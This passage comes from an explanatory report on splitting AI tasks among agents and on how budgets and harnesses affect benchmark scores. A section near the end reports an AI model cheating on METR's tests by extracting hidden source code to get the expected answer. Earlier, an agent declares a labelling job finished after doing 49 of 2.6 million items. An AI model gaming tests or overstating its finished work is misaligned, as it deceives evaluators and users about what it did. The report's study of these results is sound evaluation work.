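Two of the studies checked whether their findings hold for other models. Kim and colleagues used their statistical model to predict how newer models would do on BrowseComp-Plus. Its predictions for teams were off by about 6 percentage points on average, and the same arrangements tended to do well as before, though this was only one benchmark. Tran and Kiela tested several versions of Gemini without a cap on thinking tokens. Both the single agent and the sequential team did better with stronger versions, and the single agent usually stayed slightly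 ahead.

As models improve, a team has less to gain on any given benchmark, because a single agent already solves more of it. In a test of teams of up to nine agents, Kim and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while decentralized teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer. But teams may also get better at working together. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that agents were "not yet great" at coordinating and delegating in real time, and developers may be able to train them to do it better. The fairest test for a new model would use problems that it rarely solves alone and that divide as cleanly as the financial tasks did. A single agent and a vote among separate attempts would each get as many tokens as the team.

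## How far can intelligence be divided among tasks and workers?

When researchers give a team and a single agent the same total number of tokens, they vary only the number of workers. A company with its own chips can split a job among workers too, but it can also share its computing among thousands of separate jobs. Sharing works well as long as the jobs are independent, while splitting a job is harder because somebody has to combine the results.

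### Copies, speed and depth

Suppose the company's chips produce 10,000 tokens per second, enough to run 100 copies of a model at 100 tokens per second each. The number of jobs the company finishes in a day depends on how many tokens each copy generates per job.

| Tokens per job | Time for one job | Jobs per day, all copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 seconds | 864,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 seconds | 86,400 |
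| 1,000,000 | 2.8 hours | 864 |

The company can also run fewer copies at once to make each one faster. A chip that serves many copies at once can load the model's weights from memory once for all of them. A larger batch therefore produces more tokens in total, but each copy generates them more slowly, so fast answers cost more per token.

On a single job, the company can use its tokens for longer thinking or for more copies. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) compares one agent that thinks N times as long with a majority vote among N copies. Longer thinking stops helping at some point, and a vote can't correct mistakes that all the copies share. In one example, a copy is wrong 16% of the time, and no amount of thinking brings the error rate below 8%. If the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.2, a vote among very many copies is wrong about 3% of the time, so adding copies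 works better. At a correlation of 0.8, the vote is wrong about 13% of the time, so longer thinking works better. The two methods do equally well at a correlation of about 0.5. Anchan and Sen chose these numbers for illustration and didn't measure how much longer thinking can improve a real model.

When problems differ in difficulty, the company should make each additional attempt where it adds most to the chance of success. Suppose it can make ten attempts across two problems, and a verifier recognises correct answers. Each attempt succeeds 50% of the time on problem A and 10% of the time on problem B. The first attempt at A adds 50 percentage points to the chance of solving it, but the fifth adds about 3, less than the 6 or so added by a sixth attempt at B. Four attempts at A and six at B is therefore the best division, and it solves 1.41 problems on average. An equal split solves 1.38,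 so a rough division is nearly as good here. Using all ten attempts on A solves only about one problem.

### Sending easy jobs to cheap models

A company can save much more by *routing*, which means sending each job to the cheapest model that can do it. Suppose 900 of 1,000 customer questions are easy, a small model answers an easy question for one cent, and a large model answers any question for a dollar. Sending everything to the large model costs $1,000, while perfect routing costs $109.

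It is difficult to identify the hard questions without first answering them. If the router sends ten of the 100 hard questions to the small model, the company saves another ten dollars but may give ten customers a wrong answer. The company can instead try the small model on every question and send the large model only the questions whose answers fail a check. This costs $110 if the check is free and reliable. Routing is therefore easiest for work that a program can test, such as software, and hardest for advice that only an expert could judge.

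### Paying once or paying every time

Developers can also use more computing power in training so that each later answer needs less. If an extra $10 million of training makes every answer one cent cheaper, it pays for itself after a billion answers. A company that wants only a single theorem proved would do better to run an existing model for longer.

In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can make this kind of investment themselves. They gave each agent a batch of 2.6 to 5.6 million similar items and ten hours to label them all. One task was to judge whether a product matched a shopper's search. The agent could use one graphics chip and 5 million tokens, or roughly one or two tokens per item, so it couldn't ask a language model about each one. It had to build a method that used less computation per item, such as a short program or a small model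 trained for the task.

Claude Opus 5 did this well on two of the three tasks. The table compares its tools with asking Opus 5 about every item separately. Both scores run from 0 to 1. The researchers used a sample of 1,000 items to estimate the cost and score of asking directly.

| Task | Score, asking directly | Score, built tool | Cost, asking directly | Cost, built tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
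| Matching products to searches | 0.609 | 0.499 | $17,273 | $26.28 |
| Extracting details from product listings | 0.483 | 0.461 | $27,914 | $31.40 |

On the matching task, the tool kept about 82% of the score at one 657th of the cost. Asking directly costs about two thirds of a cent per item, so the $26.28 spent on the tool would pay for about 4,000 items. If the tool would have cost the same to build for a smaller batch, asking directly would be cheaper for an owner with 500 items, while building the tool would be cheaper for one with a million.

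In 48 of 60 runs, the agent scored below the range the researchers expected from asking the same model directly. In 31 runs, it also did worse than a simple script that used the same token budget to train a small model on a larger one's answers. GPT 5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 both scored about 0.44 when asked directly to extract product details, but their tools scored 0.405 and 0.154.

Some failures had little to do with the task. Eight runs ran out of tokens before delivering a complete set of answers. In another, the agent saw a 49-line preview of the file, labelled 49 of the 2.6 million items, and declared the job finished. But budget management wasn't the main problem. When the researchers repeated the runs that had run out of tokens and let them continue past the limit, 47 of the 60 results were still below the expected range.

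The agents could also have built a router that sent difficult items back to the full model, but they almost never did. The results support giving the construction work itself to a cheap model. GLM 5.3 Flash closed 39% of the gap between uninformative and perfect answers for less than a dollar per run, while Opus 5 closed 42% for $29.

A strong general model can therefore serve a huge number of narrow jobs at very low cost, if the jobs are alike and some loss of quality is acceptable. The tool that labels shopping searches can't do anything else, so its owner gets more of that one capability but not of the model's general ability.

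### What limits the speed of a shared job

A single job is harder to divide because some of its steps have to wait for others. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out how severely this limits parallel work. If a fraction s of a job is sequential and N workers share the rest equally, the job gets faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

This formula is now called *Amdahl's law*.

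| Sequential share of the job | 10 workers | 100 workers | Limit for any number of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Suppose a report takes one researcher 100 hours, and ten of them go into deciding what to ask and combining the answers, which can't be divided among workers. A hundred researchers could finish it in 10.9 hours, but even a million would need more than ten. One researcher who worked ten times as fast would take ten hours, because extra speed shortens the indivisible part too.

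Amdahl's law overestimates the speedup from adding workers because it leaves out the time they spend coordinating. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Existing members have to take time from their work to train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to consult. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so growing from eight people to 32 raises the number of pairs from 28 to 496.

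Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for a similar effect in AI. Teams of 1 to 32 agents, all running Kimi K2, built eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. The number of tokens per agent fell until teams reached about eight agents, then rose.

Total token use rose with every increase in the number of agents, so one agent always used the fewest tokens. The results therefore don't show that eight is the best team size. Tokens per agent can fall simply because each agent does a smaller share of the work. Suppose an application takes 32,000 tokens of programming, and every pair of agents uses another 1,000 tokens to coordinate.

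| Agents | Total tokens | Tokens per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 4 | 38,000 | 9,500 |
| 8 | 60,000 | 7,500 |
| 16 | 152,000 | 9,500 |

These invented numbers reproduce the pattern, with a minimum at eight agents, although eight use almost twice as many tokens as one. To choose a team size, the company would also need to know how good each application was and how long it took, but Wu and colleagues didn't report either for the different sizes.

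They did test a remedy Brooks recommended for people, in which a coordinator gives specialists separate roles and most messages pass through the coordinator. The number of connections grows in proportion to the number of agents rather than to its square. On five applications, this team completed about 86% of the required functions, compared with 82% for Claude Code, a commercial coding agent. It used about the same number of tokens but took a third longer on average, mostly because of one slow task. With only five tasks, the difference in quality means little. This structure avoided the worst drawbacks of a team but didn't show much benefit from using one.

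### Can many weak workers replace a strong one?

Economists often count labour in interchangeable units, which treats a job as what Steiner called an additive task. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives the example of ten therapists, who can see ten times as many patients as one. On such tasks, enough weak workers can always replace a strong one.

The economist Michael Kremer described the opposite case in his 1993 *O-ring theory*. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, although thousands of other parts worked. In a simplified version of his model, each worker does one step, and the product's value is

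value = V × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where V is the value of a perfect product and each q is the share of value that survives that worker's step on average. Two workers with a q of 0.5 don't add up to one perfect worker, and a single bad step can ruin everything else.

The model also implies that good workers are most valuable alongside other good workers. Suppose two workshops each need two people, and the available workers have q values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. If the two best work together, the workshops produce 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 units of value. If each workshop gets one good worker and one poor one, the total is only 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. If units of labour were interchangeable, the pairing would make no difference.

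A firm can often make up for low quality with more workers if several people do the same step and compare results, although Kremer assumed it can't. The next table uses the ten-step proof again, but now nobody can check the steps, so the workers have to vote. It assumes their errors are independent.

| Who does each step | Chance that a step is right | Chance that all ten are right | Pieces of work |
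|---|---|---|---|
| One worker who is right 90% of the time | 90% | 35% | 10 |
| Majority vote of three such workers | 97.2% | 75% | 30 |
| Majority vote of five such workers | 99.1% | 92% | 50 |
| One worker who is right 99% of the time | 99% | 90% | 10 |

Matching the excellent worker takes a vote of five ordinary workers on each step, as three are too few. The vote is cheaper if the excellent worker costs more than five times as much as an ordinary one.

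This only works if several workers can do the same job and vote on the result, as when five radiologists read the same X-ray. It doesn't work for removing an appendix, which can only be done once. The workers must also be capable of every step. If they are usually wrong on even one of the ten steps, voting makes that step less reliable, and the whole job can't succeed more often than that step does.

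AI Impacts summarises a 1932 study by Shaw that shows both a benefit and a limit of working in groups. Shaw gave reasoning problems to individuals and to groups of four. Groups did much better on the problems that at least one individual or group solved, mainly because they succeeded more often. No individual or group solved the last two problems.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a cheap model to finish a very long task by taking votes on each step. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). In earlier tests, language models without tools did well with up to five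 or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

The researchers gave each move to a new agent. It received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and it returned the next move and the new position. The program asked for more answers until one of them was k votes ahead of every other. If an agent is right with probability p, and all wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the correct answer wins the vote with probability

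1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The researchers found error rates of about one in 1,000 for answers of normal length. The table shows how much the required lead matters over the whole puzzle at that rate.

| Required lead in votes | Chance of finishing without an error |
|---|---|
| 1 | practically 0% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

The researchers chose a lead of three votes, and GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, made every move correctly. The method is efficient because the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Even with an error rate of one in ten, a lead of eight would give more than a 90% chance of completing the puzzle.

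Voting on longer pieces would have been far more expensive, because two answers count as the same only if all their moves match. An agent that gets 99% of moves right will get 1,000 in a row right about once in 23,000 tries. Meyerson and colleagues also estimated that more advanced reasoning models would have cost thousands of dollars more, since even with a perfect model they would have had to pay for each of the million moves.

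The agents' errors were not fully independent. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. The program therefore discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, but one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

The result shows that many cheap workers can replace an expensive one on a job of this kind. But the researchers supplied the strategy, and they say they tested only how well the agents carried it out. A short computer program could also have made the moves. Somebody had already done the hardest part of dividing the work, which was finding steps an agent could take without knowing the rest.

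A second puzzle shows how much the method depends on uniformly easy steps. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two rows of n pieces by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, also supplied the strategy and let agents vote on each move, but didn't discard suspicious answers. With OpenAI's o4-mini model, this failed with more than 11 pieces on each side, even though the puzzle takes only 168 moves with 12. Most moves were easy, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time, so extra votes only confirmed the mistake.

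Giving the agents slightly larger tasks helped. When the votes on a move were split, Pushkin and Abbé had agents plan eight moves ahead, which can expose a mistake that looks reasonable on its own. With this change, o4-mini solved puzzles with up to 13 pieces on each side. Different models also tended to fail on different moves, so a mixed group might get past steps where any number of copies of one model would fail.

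### When nobody has listed the steps

Most difficult problems don't come with a list of steps. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed solving them by repeated delegation. A person breaks a question into smaller ones and hands them to assistants, who can break them down further, until each piece is simple enough to answer quickly. *Factored cognition* is the hypothesis that people or AI systems can do complex thinking this way, even if each sees only a small part of the problem. If it is true, many workers of modest ability could together do work that would otherwise need a genius.

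In one experiment by Ought, a non-profit that focused on this problem, participants judged short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each person saw only one step of an argument and did not see the review. Their combined judgments exposed some of the false claims, because an argument for a false claim often contained an implausible step. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, even though the arguments had only one to five steps, and Ought called the method brittle in that form.

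*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment in which people took short turns on the same mathematical problem. Some of the work divided easily. For example, one problem about prime numbers needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and a person could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the whole problem. But each newcomer had to work out what the others had done, and one participant later said the experience had changed how they documented their own projects.

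These experiments are weak evidence against factored cognition, because it may need far more workers than anyone could hire. If every question splits into three smaller ones, ten rounds of splitting produce 59,049 questions. Copies of an AI could answer that many, but supporters still have to show that hard questions break into easy ones. A mathematician may need to have a whole problem in mind to notice that a question about numbers is really about curves.

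In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. The World Team had 24 hours to choose each move by vote. Four young players recommended moves, and team members shared their analysis on a public forum. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and later said he had never put so much effort into a game.

The team played far better than its average member could have, partly because players could split up the lines of play to analyse. But the voters usually followed the recommendation of Irina Krush, a 15-year-old American who organised much of the analysis, so the quality of the moves depended heavily on a few strong players. Some participants also used chess programs. We can't tell from a single game how much each of these contributed, or whether a larger crowd would have won, but the game does show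 that 50,000 players are not equivalent to one player with 50,000 times the skill.

### The cost of handing work over

Even when a job has clear steps, dividing it requires each worker to tell the next what has happened. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives the example of repairing a program in three steps: reading the failed test, finding the cause and writing the correction. One agent only has to do the three steps. Three agents have to do the same steps and also write and understand two messages, so dividing the job only adds work unless one of them brings new information or a new ability.

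This assumes that the single agent does the third step as well as it would without the earlier work in its context. But language models often make more mistakes as the context gets longer. Anchan and Sen call this loss the *attention tax* and the loss from passing on a summary the *handoff tax*. Splitting a job helps when the attention tax it avoids is larger than the handoff tax it adds.

In the simplest version of their model, a single agent adds k tokens to its context at each step, and each extra token increases the loss on a step by λ. Here "loss" is the negative logarithm of the chance of success, which for small numbers is nearly the same as the chance of failure. After L steps, the agent has carried about kL/2 extra tokens on average, so the attention tax is about λkL/2 per step. If a new agent takes over after every step, each handoff costs h, and reading a summary of s tokens costs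 another λs. Splitting is therefore better when the number of steps L is greater than

2(h + λs) / (λk)

Anchan and Sen give the example of an agent that keeps a ledger. Each transaction adds 400 tokens, each token adds five millionths to the loss, a handoff adds 0.02, and the summary is 300 tokens long. The formula gives a threshold of 21.5 transactions, so a single agent does better on ledgers of up to 21 transactions, and a chain of agents does better on longer ones.

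The chain can improve further if agents don't hand over after every transaction. If each agent does m steps, the handoff costs h/m per step, while the growing context costs about λkm/2. For a long job, the sum is smallest when m is

√(2h / (λk))

or about 4.5 steps in the example. Expensive handoffs call for longer shifts, and a model that loses accuracy quickly calls for shorter ones.

Anchan and Sen tested the model on ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions, using gpt-oss-20b, a small language model from OpenAI. Some transactions referred to earlier ones only by number, so the agent had to find the amount in its context or in the notes it had received. In the split system, each agent processed five transactions and then wrote a note for the next. The table shows how often the final balance was exactly right.

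| Transactions | One agent | A new agent every five transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The single agent got 2.7% of steps wrong when its context was below 2,000 tokens and 71% when it was above 36,000. Anchan and Sen used error rates like these, and separate tests of the handoff, to predict how often the split system would succeed. When the grading ignored percentage fees, the predictions were within 9 percentage points of the actual success rate at every length.

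The experiment supports the general idea more than the exact formula. The model predicted that splitting would start to help at about ten transactions, but the shortest ledger had 20, so the experiment didn't test that threshold. The handoff tax was also too small to measure well, and the results are consistent with zero. On the 20-transaction ledgers, the split system wrote about twice as many tokens as the single agent because of its notes. With 100 transactions, the two systems wrote about the same amount, but the single agent read ten times as much because it reread its growing history at every step.

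Whether a long context does harm depends on the task. In a separate test, Anchan and Sen put irrelevant text in front of arithmetic problems. The same model's calculations were wrong about 6% of the time, both with no extra text and with 63,000 tokens. But with the longest text, it left out the requested answer line a quarter of the time. A company would therefore have good reason to split this work if its software reads the answer line, but would gain nothing if it only needs the right number.

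The model helps reconcile results that seem to conflict. Tran and Kiela's theorem assumes that a single agent makes perfect use of everything it reads, so there is no attention tax and every handoff loses information. The Minecraft planning tasks, where teams did much worse than single agents, were also short enough for one agent to keep everything in view. In the Towers of Hanoi, each agent passed on the complete position of the disks rather than a summary, so the handoffs lost almost no information, even over a million steps.

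Dividing a task doesn't help a worker that also fails on the short pieces. Anchan and Sen cite an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which an expert divided a financial task with long price tables among several agents. GPT-5's score rose from 57 to 96.5, but that of GPT-4o, an older model, rose only from 22.1 to 22.6. Removing the difficulty of attending to a long input helped the model that could already do the parts.

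A single agent can get the same benefit by writing a note, clearing its context and continuing from the note. In Anchan and Sen's model, this is identical to a handoff between two agents, because the same weights process the same text. We could describe the system that kept the 100-transaction ledger as 20 workers or as one worker that started afresh 20 times, and its accuracy and token use would be the same.

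## How much does a test score depend on the computing budget and the software around the model?

In Anchan and Sen's ledger experiment, a model kept more accurate accounts when the harness made it start afresh from notes. Its weights were the same either way, so neither result measured the model alone. A score reflects the model, the harness and the inference budget together. The effect of the harness and budget varies greatly from test to test.

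### Raising the usual budget

Testers normally stop a model after a certain number of tokens, steps or minutes, so a model that fails may have been unable to solve the task or may have run out of budget. To separate these explanations, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, gave models far larger budgets than usual. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, they tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with caps of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt.

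Their main experiment tested three successive Claude Opus models and three successive GPT-5 models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. All six ran in the same simple harness. When the context reached 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the earlier text with the model's own summary (called *compaction*), so an attempt could continue far beyond the context window. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, the harness reported whether each answer was right, and in the other half it only confirmed receipt. For two further benchmarks, both on hacking, the researchers reused results from earlier tests with caps of 50 million and 100 million tokens.

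The table shows how much the average score rose between the usual budget and the new cap. Where the usual budget is a range, the table uses its upper end. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget, which makes the benchmarks easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | New cap, tokens | Gain, percentage points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
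| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores seem to rise very little, but the new cap was only about a third higher than the usual maximum. At the same rate, a tenfold increase in the cap would add about nine points. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, because the researchers had only 12 problems. Each problem is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is about one and a half problems.

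McFadyen and colleagues also checked where the curves level off. They called a curve flat if its slope over the last doubling of the budget was less than one point per tenfold increase. On HealthBench, the curves for all six models were flat by 16,000 tokens. On TerminalBench, all six were still improving at 10 million tokens, and on a set of 71 short hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving.

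A model's score can stop rising with a larger computing budget for opposite reasons. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, scores levelled off for both the oldest and newest of the five models tested. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, probably got stuck at a step it couldn't do, whereas the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the steps.

### What newer models do with a large budget

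Newer models may score higher because they solve new tasks, solve the old ones more consistently, or need fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's *reach* if the model solved it in at least two separate attempts. Later models reached more tasks on all six benchmarks in the analysis, solved the tasks within their reach more reliably on every benchmark except HealthBench, and needed fewer tokens on only four.

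On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the hacking challenges, the newly solved tasks were mostly the harder ones. A budget that was large enough for an older model can therefore cut off a newer one while it is still making progress. If two models both get a million tokens, but only the newer one could have benefited from ten million, the test understates the newer model's lead.

A small computing budget usually doesn't reverse the order of the models, though. The newer models also tended to start succeeding at smaller budgets, so a test with a small budget could still show which model was better even when it understated the difference.

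### One long attempt or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared a single attempt that could use the whole budget with ten attempts that could each use a tenth of it. They counted the ten attempts as a success if any one of them was right.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten attempts take the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
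| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

HealthBench scores rose 28 points with more attempts but barely rose with longer ones. A test can therefore seem insensitive to the budget just because of how the tester spent it. On the three benchmarks that require tools and many steps, even short attempts need millions of tokens to be useful. Newer models benefited less from splitting the budget, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten attempts than with one.

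Submitting several answers within one attempt raised scores on all five benchmarks, by 6 to 17 points. Telling the model whether its answer was right made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25 points with feedback and 9 without it. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and HealthBench, feedback had no clear effect on eventual success.

These scores measure coverage, meaning that a model got credit if any of its submissions was right, even when it received no feedback. A user with no way to check which submission was right would get worse results. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

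### The same model under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. It comes from ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published in September 2026, reports two sets of results for the model, each from a different harness. The *Standard* harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The *Provider Adapter* harness uses features that OpenAI designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations.

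| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

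Astra did far better, and cost less, under the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning switched off than under the Standard harness with reasoning at maximum. On games solved under both harnesses at the same setting, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. Under the Standard harness, the best score also cost the least, probably because a model that understands a game wastes fewer moves. The reasoning setting is therefore a poor guide to how much computing a system will use.

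The Standard harness is like an exam in which candidates forget everything at the end of each page except what they wrote in the margin. This is harsh, but equally so for every model. ARC Prize argues that this harness measures how models compare through the same minimal interface, while the other measures how well a model does with the tools its maker built for it. ARC Prize now publishes both results.

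Press reports sometimes compared scores from different harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra was still far ahead, but part of the reported gap came from the software. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported in July that retaining reasoning and turning on compaction tripled Sol's score. OpenAI has an interest in the more favourable harness, but ARC Prize's own runs confirm that these features matter.

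A better-known or more elaborate harness doesn't always help. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared its own simple harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. METR (2026) found that neither product did better, at least with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard mathematics problems in OpenAI's web app and six in Epoch's harness. Only four problems were the same, so it solved eight in total. Chance may explain some of the difference between the runs.

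### Three hundred dollars per theorem

A tester can also set the budget in money. FrontierMath Erdős is a benchmark of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that in the official run, five models had one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

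Epoch also made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and variations in the harness. Across all attempts, it solved five.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch doesn't treat five out of 68 as a score, because it tried some problems more often than others and changed the conditions along the way. The attempts still show that spending more solves more problems, but at a higher cost per problem. The official run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 for each problem solved. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each distinct problem solved. Some of this money went to solving problems 74 and 126 again, but much of it went to 172 attempts at problems that Astra never solved.

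An underestimate of prices in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* shows how directly the score depends on the spending limit. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the harness calculated costs using GPT-5.6 Sol's. The real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that should have stopped at $300 used up to $572. The researchers recalculated every cost and removed one solution, a disproof of problem 1 that had cost $405. The recalculated costs also let us work out the score at several limits from the same run.

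| Limit per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| $200 | 0 |
| $300 | 2 |
| $500 | 3 |

These figures are approximate because the harness showed Astra how much money it had left, and the model paced its work accordingly. It might have worked differently if it had been shown a different limit.

By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. The 17 solutions include everyone's efforts, with or without AI and at any cost, so they don't contradict Astra's 3%, which is the result for one model given one attempt and $300.

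### When a model cheats on the test

Even with a fixed harness and budget, the scoring rules can greatly change a result. METR's best-known measure is the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length is measured by how long a skilled person would need, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take skilled people two hours.

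When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
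| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

A cheating attempt is a failure for a customer who wants working software. But it isn't good evidence that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, so the lowest figure may understate the model's ability. Leaving the attempts out seems fairer, but it makes the interval very wide because METR then had no data for several of the longest tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as robust. It adds that the harness's prompts and the tasks' wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the harness influences this result too.

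Long tasks are also scarce. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, so a horizon of 71 or 270 hours is mostly extrapolation. Changing the tasks and testing software also changes the results for old models, even though the models themselves are the same. When METR introduced its current collection and new software in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% (METR, 2026). METR's estimate of how long horizons take to double, for models since 2023, fell from 165 days to 131.

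### Two curves that cross

The computing budget can determine which of two models scores higher. Suppose a tester runs models F and G on the same tasks with four different budgets.

| Budget per task | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 15% |
| $10 | 50% | 45% |
| $100 | 55% | 70% |
| $1,000 | 56% | 80% |

F finds easy solutions quickly and then gets stuck. G needs a lot of computing before it achieves much, but keeps improving. If we connect these points with straight lines on a logarithmic scale, the curves cross at about $18.

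Whether F or G is stronger depends on the budget per task. A tester who allows $10 per task will report that F is stronger, one who allows $100 will report that G is, and both will be right about what they measured. A client with $1,000 and 1,000 tasks can spend $1 on each, so F will complete about 400 and G about 150. With the same money and only ten tasks, the client can spend $100 on each, so F will complete between five and six, and G seven.

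Averaging scores across budgets still requires choosing which budgets to include. F has the higher average over the first three rows, at 48% to 43%, but G leads by 52.5% to about 50% when all four are included. This choice is like choosing the weights for programming and planning in the earlier example of agents A and B. An index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index therefore depends on the budgets that testers chose for the benchmarks it combines.

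The crossing point also depends on the unit used to measure the computing budget. If G's developer halves its price, the curves cross at about $7 instead of $18, although neither model has improved. The price cut would not move the curves on a graph of scores against tokens.

If one model scores highest at every computing budget, we can rank it first without choosing a budget. McFadyen and colleagues' results suggest that this is common when a company replaces a model with its successor. The ranking is more likely to change with the budget when the models are of different kinds, such as a small, cheap model and a large one that reasons at length.

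### The case for fixed budgets

Measuring a whole curve is expensive. The five main benchmarks in the UK study had 398 tasks in total, so testing six models ten times on each task takes nearly 24,000 attempts. METR already skips some models because it lacks capacity, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If testers had to find the point where every curve levels off, they could test far fewer models, and only wealthy organisations could check their results.

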